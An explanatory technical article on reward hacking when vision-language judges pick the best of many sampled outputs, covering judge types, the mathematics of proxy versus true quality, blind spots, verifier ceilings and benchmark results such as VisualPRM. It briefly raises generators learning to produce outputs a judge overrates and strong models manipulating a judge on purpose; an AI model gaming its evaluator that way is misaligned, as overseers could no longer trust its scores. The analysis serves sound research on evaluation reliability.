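# Reward hacking when a vision-language judge selects the best of many outputs

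## How a vision-language judge picks one answer from many

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without retraining it. A program samples N outputs for one prompt, a scoring function rates each one, and the program returns the highest-rated one. When the task involves images, the scorer is often a vision-language model, which is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Researchers call such a scorer a judge, a critic or a reward model. *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, traces the method to 2021 work on maths word problems and lists uses in image generation, visual reasoning and robot control.

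A judge only estimates quality, so a search for the highest score will find answers that the judge overrates as well as good ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but quality does not.

### One selection from start to finish

If a bar chart shows a company's yearly sales as 40 in 2021 and 55 in 2023, the right answer to "By how much did sales rise between 2021 and 2023?" is 15.

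The image and the question go to the generator, a vision-language model that writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Suppose the program runs the generator eight times. These eight outputs are the candidate pool:

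- Five candidates read both bars correctly and answer 15, some of them in a single clipped line.
- Two use the 2022 bar by mistake and answer 8.
- One reads the 2023 bar as 65. It names both bars, explains the axis, subtracts without error and concludes, in assured prose, that sales rose by 25.

The judge then receives the image, the question and the candidates, and scores each candidate. Suppose the five correct answers get between 0.70 and 0.78, the two that used the wrong year get about 0.40, and the fluent misreading gets 0.83. The program returns the misreading's answer, 25, because it has the highest score. The user sees only that answer.

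*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that draws X₁, …, Xₙ independently from the generator, computes a score r(Xᵢ) for each, and returns the Xᵢ with the largest score. In the chart example, everything that can go wrong comes from the scoring function r.

### Scalar reward models, generative judges and process reward models

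A scalar reward model returns one number for each output. Developers usually build one by taking a trained vision-language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small "score head", which turns the model's internal state into a number. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, built a 7-billion-parameter judge this way. They trained it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For charts and documents, they took questions from existing sets such as ChartQA and DVQA and used the reference answer as the chosen one. An earlier model wrote several alternatives, and GPT-4o picked one it rated worse than the reference to be the rejected answer.

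The training works on differences between scores. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, treats σ of the gap as the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction gives 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down over many thousands of pairs, which pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down.

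The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. This doesn't affect best-of-N, where all candidates answer the same prompt, but it means the 0.83 in the chart example can't be read as an 83% chance of being right.

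The judge also learns any difference between the chosen and rejected answers in its training pairs, intended or not. Li and colleagues trained one judge to prefer human captions over the generator's captions for the same images. In every best-of-N test, that judge picked captions with more invented objects. They attribute such failures to pairs that differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy. Similarly, a chart judge is unlikely to learn to penalize a misread bar in well-written prose if its training pairs seldom include that combination.

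A generative judge writes its verdict as text. Any vision-language model can serve as one if the prompt asks for a verdict, though dedicated training helps. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to show the model a prompt with two answers and train it to produce the label of the answer that people preferred. Newer versions write out their reasoning before the label. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) turns the task into a multiple-choice question with two to four candidates, and the judge ends its reasoning with a letter. To create training questions with a known best answer, it uses a model to plant errors in good answers, including objects that are not in the image and misread text. These questions are closer to the chart example than ordinary preference data is.

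Ratings are the other common format. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a study of chart questions, had generative judges either choose the better of two answers or rate a single answer from 1 to 5. Some prompts included the correct answer and others did not. Only the prompts without it resemble best-of-N in practice, because someone who already has the correct answer doesn't need to select one.

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 produces ties at the top, and one that compares two answers at a time needs seven comparisons to find the best of eight in a knockout tournament, or 28 in a full round robin. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems with a scalar reward model that reads all the candidates together and scores them in one pass. The paper also tests whether general-purpose models from 2025, used as generative judges, could find the answer that people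 had ranked first among four. On images, GPT-5 found it 87.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On video, all three scored near 50%. GPT-5 had also written some of the candidate image answers, so part of its lead may come from a preference for its own style.

A judge can combine the scalar and generative approaches. *BaseReward* (2025) lists a hybrid in which the model writes a critique and a score head then turns it into a number.

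A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution and combines the step scores. Its training data needs a label on every step, which is slow and expensive for people to produce. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) automated the labelling by having a model complete each partial solution 16 times and counting a step as correct if at least one completion reached the right final answer. This rule is lenient because a step that misreads a bar in a chart still counts as correct if a single completion happens to recover from the error.

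How the judge combines the steps can decide the outcome. Suppose the fluent misreading has four steps with scores of 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and a plainer correct solution gets 0.70 on all four. Averaging gives the misreading 0.75 and the correct solution 0.70, so the wrong answer wins. Taking the lowest step score gives 0.20 against 0.70, and the correct answer wins. (VisualPRM averages by default.)

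### Proxy score and true quality

The judge's output, whatever its form, is a proxy score for true quality. True quality is what the user wants, such as a correct number for the chart question, a good rating from human readers for a caption, or an object in the right place for a robot. In everyday use, the selecting program has only the proxy score. Researchers can measure true quality when they run a test for which they have the answers.

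Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as what happens when stronger selection, for instance from a larger N, keeps raising the proxy score but starts to lower true quality past some point. They call that point the hacking threshold and compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In a milder case, true quality merely stops improving, so further selection wastes computation without making the answers worse.

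A single wrong pick about one chart is only an error. The problem becomes reward hacking if the judge regularly overrates fluent misreadings and larger pools of answers contain more of them.

Some judges miss visual errors in an answer when its reasoning is intact. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct answers and changed only a visual detail such as a colour, a count or a position, leaving the reasoning as it was. They then checked whether judges still ranked the correct version first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to do so in 30.5% of cases, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, failed in 23.5%.

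Misreading the image explains less than half of these errors. Park and colleagues also asked each judge directly about the detail in question. Misreading the image accounted for 14.0 percentage points of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate. In another 16.4 points, the model answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response. For Flex-Judge, the figures were 9.4 and 14.1 points. Both models are small, so these rates may not hold for leading systems. The second kind of failure is more worrying because better vision alone might not remove it.

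### What to compare a selected answer with

Best-of-N accuracy means little without baselines for comparison. The lowest baseline is a single sample, which shows how the generator performs without selection. Random choice from the pool should match it on average, as long as the single answer comes from the same sampling settings. In the VisualPRM experiments, which used InternVL2.5-8B as the generator on seven reasoning benchmarks, a single sample scored 32.8 and random choice 33.0. When InternVL2.5-8B judged its own candidates, it scored 33.2, only 0.4 points above a single sample despite eight times the generation. It gave most solutions similar scores. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) cautions that a model judging itself may also overrate its own responses.

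Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that most candidates agree on and needs no judge. In the chart example it returns 15, because five of the eight candidates give that answer. It is hard to beat. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on three vision benchmarks with three generators of 8 billion parameters or fewer. On average, one random sample was right 50.8% of the time, the candidate with the top VisConf score 53.8%, and the majority answer 55.4%. A vote weighted by the VisConf scores did best, at 56.4%. These scores come from the generator's own confidence and its attention to the image, so the comparison does not show how a separate judge would have done.

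Voting fails when the generator keeps making the same mistake. If five of the eight candidates had read the 2023 bar as 65, the vote would have returned 25, and only a judge could have chosen the minority answer. Li and colleagues compared voting with their own scalar reward models and found that either can do better. On two standard reasoning benchmarks, majority vote beat the judge by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On hard questions where the majority answer was wrong for 32% of prompts, two of their judges beat the vote by 7.2 and 10.8 points. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which rules it out for captions and images.

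Oracle selection picks with perfect knowledge of true quality, so it sets the upper limit for any selector. It succeeds whenever the pool holds at least one good candidate. If each draw is correct with probability p, the chance of this in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1 and N = 16, it is about 81%. Real selectors gain less from additional samples. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a text-only study, the oracle's success rate approached 100% as the number of samples grew, while majority vote, reward-model choice and a combination of the two all levelled off before 100 samples.

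A judge can be measured by how much of the gap between random choice and the oracle it closes. Li and colleagues had an image generator, Qwen-Image, make 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts. Random choice passed an automatic check 76.5% of the time and the oracle 95.6%, a gap of 19.1 points. Their best judge gained 5.4 of those points, a little over a quarter. Another of their judges, trained only on captions, scored 6.5 points below random choice. The check was an object detector, so even "true quality" here is a proxy for how a person would judge the pictures.

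### Selection compared with training

The same judge can also train a generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The generator produces outputs, the reward model (here the judge) scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the judge overrates fluent misreadings, the generator can learn to write them. It will then write them by default, possibly on questions the judge never scored, and will continue after the judge is removed.

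Selection does not change the generator's weights, so setting N to 1 restores the original behaviour. Selection can also return only what the generator already produces, which limits both the damage and the benefit. An output with probability p in a single draw is returned with probability at most N × p, because it must first appear in the pool, whereas training has no such fixed cap. When N is 16, a bizarre answer that the generator writes once in a million draws can reach the user at most 16 times in a million, however much the judge overrates it.

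The cap also limits how often best-of-N can select good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves a guarantee for best-of-N. The number of draws it requires grows with how much rarer good answers are from the generator than from a model skilled at the task. The proof assumes selection by the task's real reward, so it describes the best case. If the generator never reads the 2023 bar correctly, no judge can select a candidate that does.

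Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks every pair correctly will always return the best candidate in the pool, even if the scores are nearly equal. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that training can still be very slow with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives the generator's likely outputs almost the same score.

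In practice, a system often uses a judge both to select answers and to train a model. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that model judges filter training data, select outputs and supply training rewards, so a preference for fluent reasoning that the image doesn't support can affect both what users see and what the next model learns. Zang and colleagues trained a chat model against their judge's scores, then sampled several answers from the model and had the same judge choose among them.

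## Why more candidates can make the chosen answer worse

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates, because each extra candidate is another chance for a rare scoring error. Whether the chosen answer improves, levels off or gets worse depends on which effect grows faster.

The judge's average error is a poor predictor of whether adding candidates will make the chosen answer worse. A judge that is nearly always right can choose badly from a hundred candidates, while one with large errors can be safe with a thousand if those errors are spread evenly over good and bad outputs.

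### Random error slows the gains

Suppose candidate quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score equals quality plus a random error, which follows the same distribution and is independent of quality.

The expected maximum of eight draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.42, so an oracle choosing from eight candidates would gain 1.42 standard deviations over a single draw. The judge picks the candidate with the highest score, which is quality plus error. The variances of quality and error add up, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the top score among eight averages 1.42 × 1.41, or about 2.0. Since quality and error vary equally, half of that top score comes from quality and half from error. On average, the chosen candidate is about 1.0 standard deviation better than a single draw, and its score overstates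 its quality by about 1.0.

Adding candidates keeps improving the chosen answer, but slowly. The gain in quality rises from 1.77 standard deviations with 100 candidates to 2.29 with 1,000. The amount by which the winning score overstates quality grows just as fast, so the score becomes a less accurate estimate even though the answer gets better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality X and error Z are independent, normal and average zero, then

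expected quality at score s = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. A noisier judge only shrinks the gain. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the best of eight gains 0.64 standard deviations instead of 1.0. When true quality falls as N grows, the judge must be making some other kind of error.

### A rare blind spot reverses the gains

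Now take a question with a right and a wrong answer, like the bar-chart question. The generator's answers fall into three groups:

- 40% are correct and get good scores.
- 59.5% are plainly wrong and get low scores.
- 0.5% are fluent misreadings, which are wrong but get the highest scores of all.

The judge picks a correct answer when the pool contains no fluent misreading and at least one correct answer. The chance of no fluent misreading in N draws is 0.995ᴺ. Subtracting the chance that all N answers are plainly wrong gives

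accuracy = 0.995ᴺ − 0.595ᴺ.

The chance that the chosen answer is correct is 40% with one candidate (N = 1) and peaks at about 94.7% at N = 9. By N = 128 it has fallen to about 53%, and from N = 183 the judge does worse than a random pick. The average winning score keeps rising, because larger pools more often contain a top-scoring misreading.

Accuracy peaks early because the benefit of adding another candidate shrinks quickly and the harm doesn't. An extra candidate helps if it is correct and all the earlier ones were plainly wrong. It does harm if it is a fluent misreading and the judge would otherwise have picked a correct answer. The ninth candidate changes the chosen answer from wrong to right in 0.63% of pools and from right to wrong in 0.47%. For the tenth, the figures are 0.37% and 0.47%, so adding it lowers accuracy overall.

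This judge would look excellent on an ordinary test, because it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.2% of the time. If the blind spot were ten times rarer, affecting 0.05% of answers, peak accuracy would rise to 99.2%, but the peak would move only from N = 9 to N = 14. Accuracy would still fall back to 40% at around N = 1,830.

If the judge gave the misreadings the same score as correct answers and broke ties at random, accuracy would level off at 0.400/0.405, or 98.8%. Accuracy falls only because the judge scores the misreadings higher than the correct answers.

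Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general rule that, as N grows, the accuracy of picking the top score approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the very top of the score range. That share is zero when only the misreadings are at the top and 98.8% when they tie with correct answers. In the limit, how well the judge ranks candidates in the rest of the range does not affect accuracy.

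### Heavy-tailed errors

Judges' errors seldom fall into such neat groups. A more general cause of decline is heavy-tailed error, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

Suppose quality still follows a bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than x standard deviations of quality is about 1/x². In a pool of 10,000, the largest error is typically around 100 standard deviations, while the best candidate is only about 3.9 above average. The top score almost certainly belongs to a candidate with a huge error. Because error is unrelated to quality, that candidate is only average, and selection has lost whatever it gained with a smaller pool. If errors also followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 3.9, so a candidate would usually need both good quality and a favorable error to win.

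Errors unrelated to quality can't make selection worse than a random pick, however heavy their tail, because raising a candidate's quality while the errors stay fixed can only increase its chance of winning. To fall below the single-sample baseline, a judge must overrate bad outputs in particular, as it does in the blind-spot example. An experimental result below that baseline is therefore a sign of a blind spot rather than of bad luck with noise.

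### The ceiling for verifiers that accept or reject

Some verifiers only accept or reject each candidate. A program might run tests on code, or a vision-language model might answer yes or no to "Is this answer correct?" The selecting program then returns one of the accepted candidates at random.

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

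tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. Sampling more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change this share, so accuracy can't rise above 75%.

Iyengar gives the exact accuracy for any N by multiplying the ceiling by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. In this example the verifier accepts 48% of candidates, so accuracy is 0.75 × (1 − 0.52ᴺ), which gives 36% at N = 1, counting a rejected answer as a failure, and 74.6% at N = 8. The formula assumes that candidates for the same question are drawn independently.

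Reducing false positives usually raises the ceiling more than catching more correct answers. In the example, halving the false positive rate f raises the ceiling to 86%, while raising the true positive rate t to 1.0 raises it only to 77%. The same verifier has a lower ceiling on harder questions. If only 10% of candidates are correct, the ceiling is 33%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same result by another route. They measure how far selection falls short of an ideal generator, and the shortfall depends on t − f, a quantity called Youden's index. Compared with a generator that is always correct, the shortfall is

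(1 − p) × (1 − p(t − f) / (tp + f(1 − p))).

The example gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.28/0.48), or 25 percentage points, which matches the 75% ceiling. If t equals f, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the ceiling is p.

The table compares the bell-curve judge, the judge with a blind spot and the verifier.

| N | Bell-curve error: gain in quality (standard deviations) | Blind spot: accuracy | Accept or reject: accuracy |
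|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 1.01 | 94.5% | 74.6% |
| 32 | 1.46 | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| 128 | 1.83 | 52.6% | 75.0% |
| 512 | 2.15 | 7.7% | 75.0% |

Real verifiers can have high false positive rates. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight text-only language-model judges to study Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, and the average ceiling across problems was about 72%. Visual judges have different rates, but the same formula applies.

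Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls instead of using one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and left the average ceiling unchanged. The judges' mistakes differed more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64. Extra votes raise the ceiling when they lower the ratio f/t.

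### When wrong answers carry a cost

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the ceiling using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. It used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as a proxy for true correctness. Most models generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

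Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. For several of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling against those tests could close the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized returning a wrong program. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

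More candidates can make the chosen answer worse because easy problems drop out of the search early. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, and 87% of attempts at them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and 13% of attempts at them are correct. The search stops at the first program that passes the tests, which accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones.

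On the first attempt, the chance of a correct program is 56% and the chance of a wrong one that passes the tests is 11%. If the tests reject that attempt, the problem is probably hard, and on the second attempt the chance of a correct program falls to 26% while the chance of a wrong one that passes rises to 19%. By the third attempt they are 15% and 21%, so the search is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. If returning a wrong program is as bad as returning a correct one is good, the search should stop after two attempts.

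In this model, the share of problems with a correct program rises from 56% to a ceiling of about 72% without ever falling, while the share with a wrong program rises from 11% to 28%. The downturn comes entirely from the harm done by wrong answers. That harm may be small for a chatbot, but an agent that deletes the wrong file does more harm than one that does nothing.

Changing the generator can also change f. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Wrong answers by stronger models look more like right ones. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because stronger models write so many fewer wrong programs that a larger share of their accepted programs is still correct.

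For judges that give scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator may solve the problem. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored maths answers by two Llama-3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When he set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

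### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often compare experiments by plotting quality against how much selection changes the distribution of outputs, instead of against the number of candidates, N. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

To calculate it, rank every output the generator could produce by its score, and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N lands at or below u only if all N draws do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density is N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

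KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula is exact if no two draws tie and an upper bound otherwise. Ties arise when different outputs get the same score or when the generator writes the same output twice. The formula gives 1.2 for N = 8, 3.9 for N = 128 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. As N grows, selection therefore moves the output further from the generator's usual behaviour, but more and more slowly.

The formula doesn't include the judge's quality, so a perfect judge and a useless one produce the same divergence when N is the same and there are no ties. A small divergence limits how much the outputs can change but doesn't show whether they improve.

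Gao and colleagues used this measure in an early, large experiment on text models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then picked the best of n answers generated by a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the picks.

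The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. The peak is at d = α/(2β). As an illustration with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25 put the peak at d = 2, or about N = 147, with a gain of 1.0. The gain is already 0.80 at N = 8, and at N = 60,000 it is still 0.66. On such a curve, a small pool gets most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow.

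Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 answers per prompt. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and β was smaller. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller generator's.

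They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, a reward model may learn to score length, and a search through thousands of answers will then find very long ones that are no better. They did not test this interpretation of β separately.

The gold model was also a learned judge, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes the gold model shared with the smaller models, or cases where it disagreed with people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for generators capable enough to manipulate a judge on purpose. Their models were too weak to do that, but today's are much stronger.

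### When a decline is certain

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove which patterns are possible. They used the same ranking from 0 to 1 and let q(u) be the true quality of outputs at place u. The expected true quality of the output chosen from N candidates is the average of q(u), weighted by N × uᴺ⁻¹. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking.

Their theorem, called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that expected true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. It has three assumptions:

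- Stronger selection must consistently shift probability towards higher-ranked outputs. Formally, if one output ranks above another, the ratio of their probabilities must rise with the selection strength.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with selection strength must be higher for higher-ranked outputs.
- True quality must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-N meets the first two. The third holds for any rating on a finite scale, after adding a constant if necessary.

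This leaves four regimes. In *monotonic improvement*, quality keeps rising with more selection. In *reward hacking*, quality rises and then falls, and the hacking threshold is the point where it peaks. In *reward grokking*, quality falls and then rises. In *immediate decline*, any selection lowers quality. Despite its name, the theorem doesn't make reward hacking inevitable for every judge, since two of the four regimes end with quality rising.

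The theorem is also too strong as stated. It fails in a variant of the blind-spot example where one answer in 10,000 is both correct and scored even higher than the fluent misreadings, with 40% of answers still correct overall. Accuracy again climbs to about 95% at N = 9, then falls to about 9% near N = 780. By N = 50,000 it recovers to 99%, because the pool now nearly always contains one of the top-scoring correct answers. This variant meets all the theorem's assumptions, yet accuracy changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, for example by rising through most of it and falling near the top.

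Khalaf and colleagues sort judges into the four regimes by whether true quality is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. This test fails on the original blind-spot example, where quality is flat at both ends because plainly wrong answers fill the bottom and misreadings fill the top. The test would allow only steady improvement or steady decline in that case.

The weights imply that going from one candidate to two helps whenever true quality correlates positively with the judge's ranking over all outputs. With a very large N, only the top of the ranking matters. If the judge is good overall but wrong at the top, adding candidates will therefore help at first and hurt later. Finding the turning point requires some measurements of true quality as well as the judge's scores.

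Khalaf and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B, a small text model, write 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy score agree with true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the chosen response rose and then fell. In a second experiment, they trained reward models with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these reward models produced the same rise and fall. With soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, quality stayed at its peak.

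### Why a low average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much a judge's average error limits the damage. They measure this error, ε², by drawing outputs from the generator and averaging the squared difference between the judge's score and the true quality. If scores and quality range from 0 to 1, a judge with ε = 0.07 is typically off by less than 0.1.

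The judge's average squared error, ε², applies to ordinary outputs. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it was before selection, so the average squared error on the chosen output can be as high as N × ε². The typical error can therefore grow with the square root of N.

In the blind-spot example, suppose the judge scores plainly wrong answers 0, correct answers just under 1, and fluent misreadings 1. Only the misreadings have a noticeable error, so ε² is about 0.005 and ε is about 0.07. At N = 128, √N × ε is about 0.8, so the bound allows an average error of up to 0.8 on the chosen answer. The actual average error is about 0.47, which is the chance that the pool contains a misreading. The bound is loose, but it correctly allows for a large error on the chosen answer even when the judge's average error looks tiny.

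The other half of their result concerns coverage, which is higher when the generator is less likely to produce the outputs that an ideal system would choose. Coverage is the ratio of the ideal system's probability for an output to the generator's, averaged over the ideal system's outputs. If the ideal system gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator does, coverage is 1/p, where p is the generator's probability of being right. It is 2.5 when the generator is right 40% of the time and 100 when it is right 1% of the time.

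Leaving out constants, and provided N is large enough to find good answers, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N falls short of the ideal system by at most about

C × log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε,

where C is the coverage number. The first term shrinks as N grows because the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the search finds more of the judge's mistakes. The best N balances the two and is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. A more accurate judge can therefore handle more candidates, and a harder task needs more of them.

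Even with the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method is on the order of ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.05 against 0.01, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does this badly on some problems, and they offer a more cautious selection rule that avoids the gap. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the ideal system never makes any output vastly more likely than the generator does. Tasks with a simple right or wrong answer meet this condition if the generator is right reasonably often.

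These worst-case results show that a decline can happen, but not how often. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found large declines with a small judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from three text benchmarks, and OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, selected among the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the harder MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

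Huang and colleagues tested the same reward model, OASST, and three larger ones on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini generating 8,192 candidates per question. With OASST, accuracy was 5.6% below that of a single sample. Errors unrelated to quality can't push accuracy below that baseline, so OASST must systematically overrate some kinds of wrong answer. The larger reward models, with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, gave gains of 4.1%, 12% and 13%. The two largest were still clearly useful with thousands of candidates, though a result at one value of N can't show whether accuracy was higher with fewer.

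## What benchmark gains from selection show

Benchmarks with known answers measure true quality directly. The judge picks a candidate without seeing the answer key, and researchers then check the pick against the key. If accuracy rises, selection really did return more right answers from that pool, whatever flaws the judge's scores have. (A right answer reached by bad reasoning still counts, which matters most for multiple-choice questions.)

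Most published results on visual reasoning show such a rise. These results come mainly from open models of 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The pools usually contain eight candidates. A majority vote, which needs no judge, often achieves much of the same rise.

### How VisualPRM scores a solution

The most detailed results are for VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter process reward model that Wang and colleagues built. They had InternVL2.5, a family of open vision-language models, write four solutions to each question, then they split each solution into at most 12 steps. A step counted as correct if any of 16 continuations from it reached the known answer. This produced about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps. Only about 10% of the steps were incorrect.

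This lenient rule passes a wrong step 56% of the time if each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering from it, and 99% of the time if the continuations just guess among four options.

Stricter rules nevertheless gave a worse judge. With eight candidates per question, accuracy fell from 41.1% under the lenient rule to 40.5% when more than an eighth of the continuations had to succeed, and to 40.0% when more than a quarter did. One training example suggests why. A solution to a question about a scanned letter opens with a harmless sentence announcing the steps to follow, and only one of the 16 continuations from there reached the known answer. A stricter rule would have labelled that sentence an error, although most continuations failed because the model found the question hard.

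VisualPRM reads the image, the question and the solution's steps in order, and predicts "+" or "−" for each step. The step's score is the probability of "+", and the solution's score is the average of its step scores.

Averaging the step scores works much better than scoring a solution by its best step, which gave 35.9%, not far above the 33.0% for a random pick. Wang and colleagues found that most solutions have a step scored close to 1 near the beginning, while mistakes tend to come in the middle. A solution that restates the question correctly can therefore score close to 1 even if later steps are wrong. When nearly every candidate has a best step close to 1, tiny differences between the early steps' scores decide the choice. Scoring by the worst step avoids this problem and gave 40.4%. Averaging does slightly better, perhaps because an error in any one step's score affects it less.

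Wang and colleagues also built VisualProcessBench, which tests whether judges can find incorrect steps. Thirteen annotators labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps, so it can't do well by approving everything. Each F1 score combines the share of steps of that kind that the judge finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones because it rarely called a step incorrect. VisualPRM's average was 62.0, compared with 60.3 for GPT-4o and 50 for guessing.

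### Eight candidates, then 128

Wang and colleagues tested selection on seven benchmarks of visual maths, logic and university-level questions. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.8% with a single answer and 41.2% when VisualPRM chose from eight. The average was only 33.2% when InternVL2.5-8B judged its own answers and 34.2% when the much larger InternVL2.5-78B judged them, so greater size alone doesn't make a general-purpose model a useful judge.

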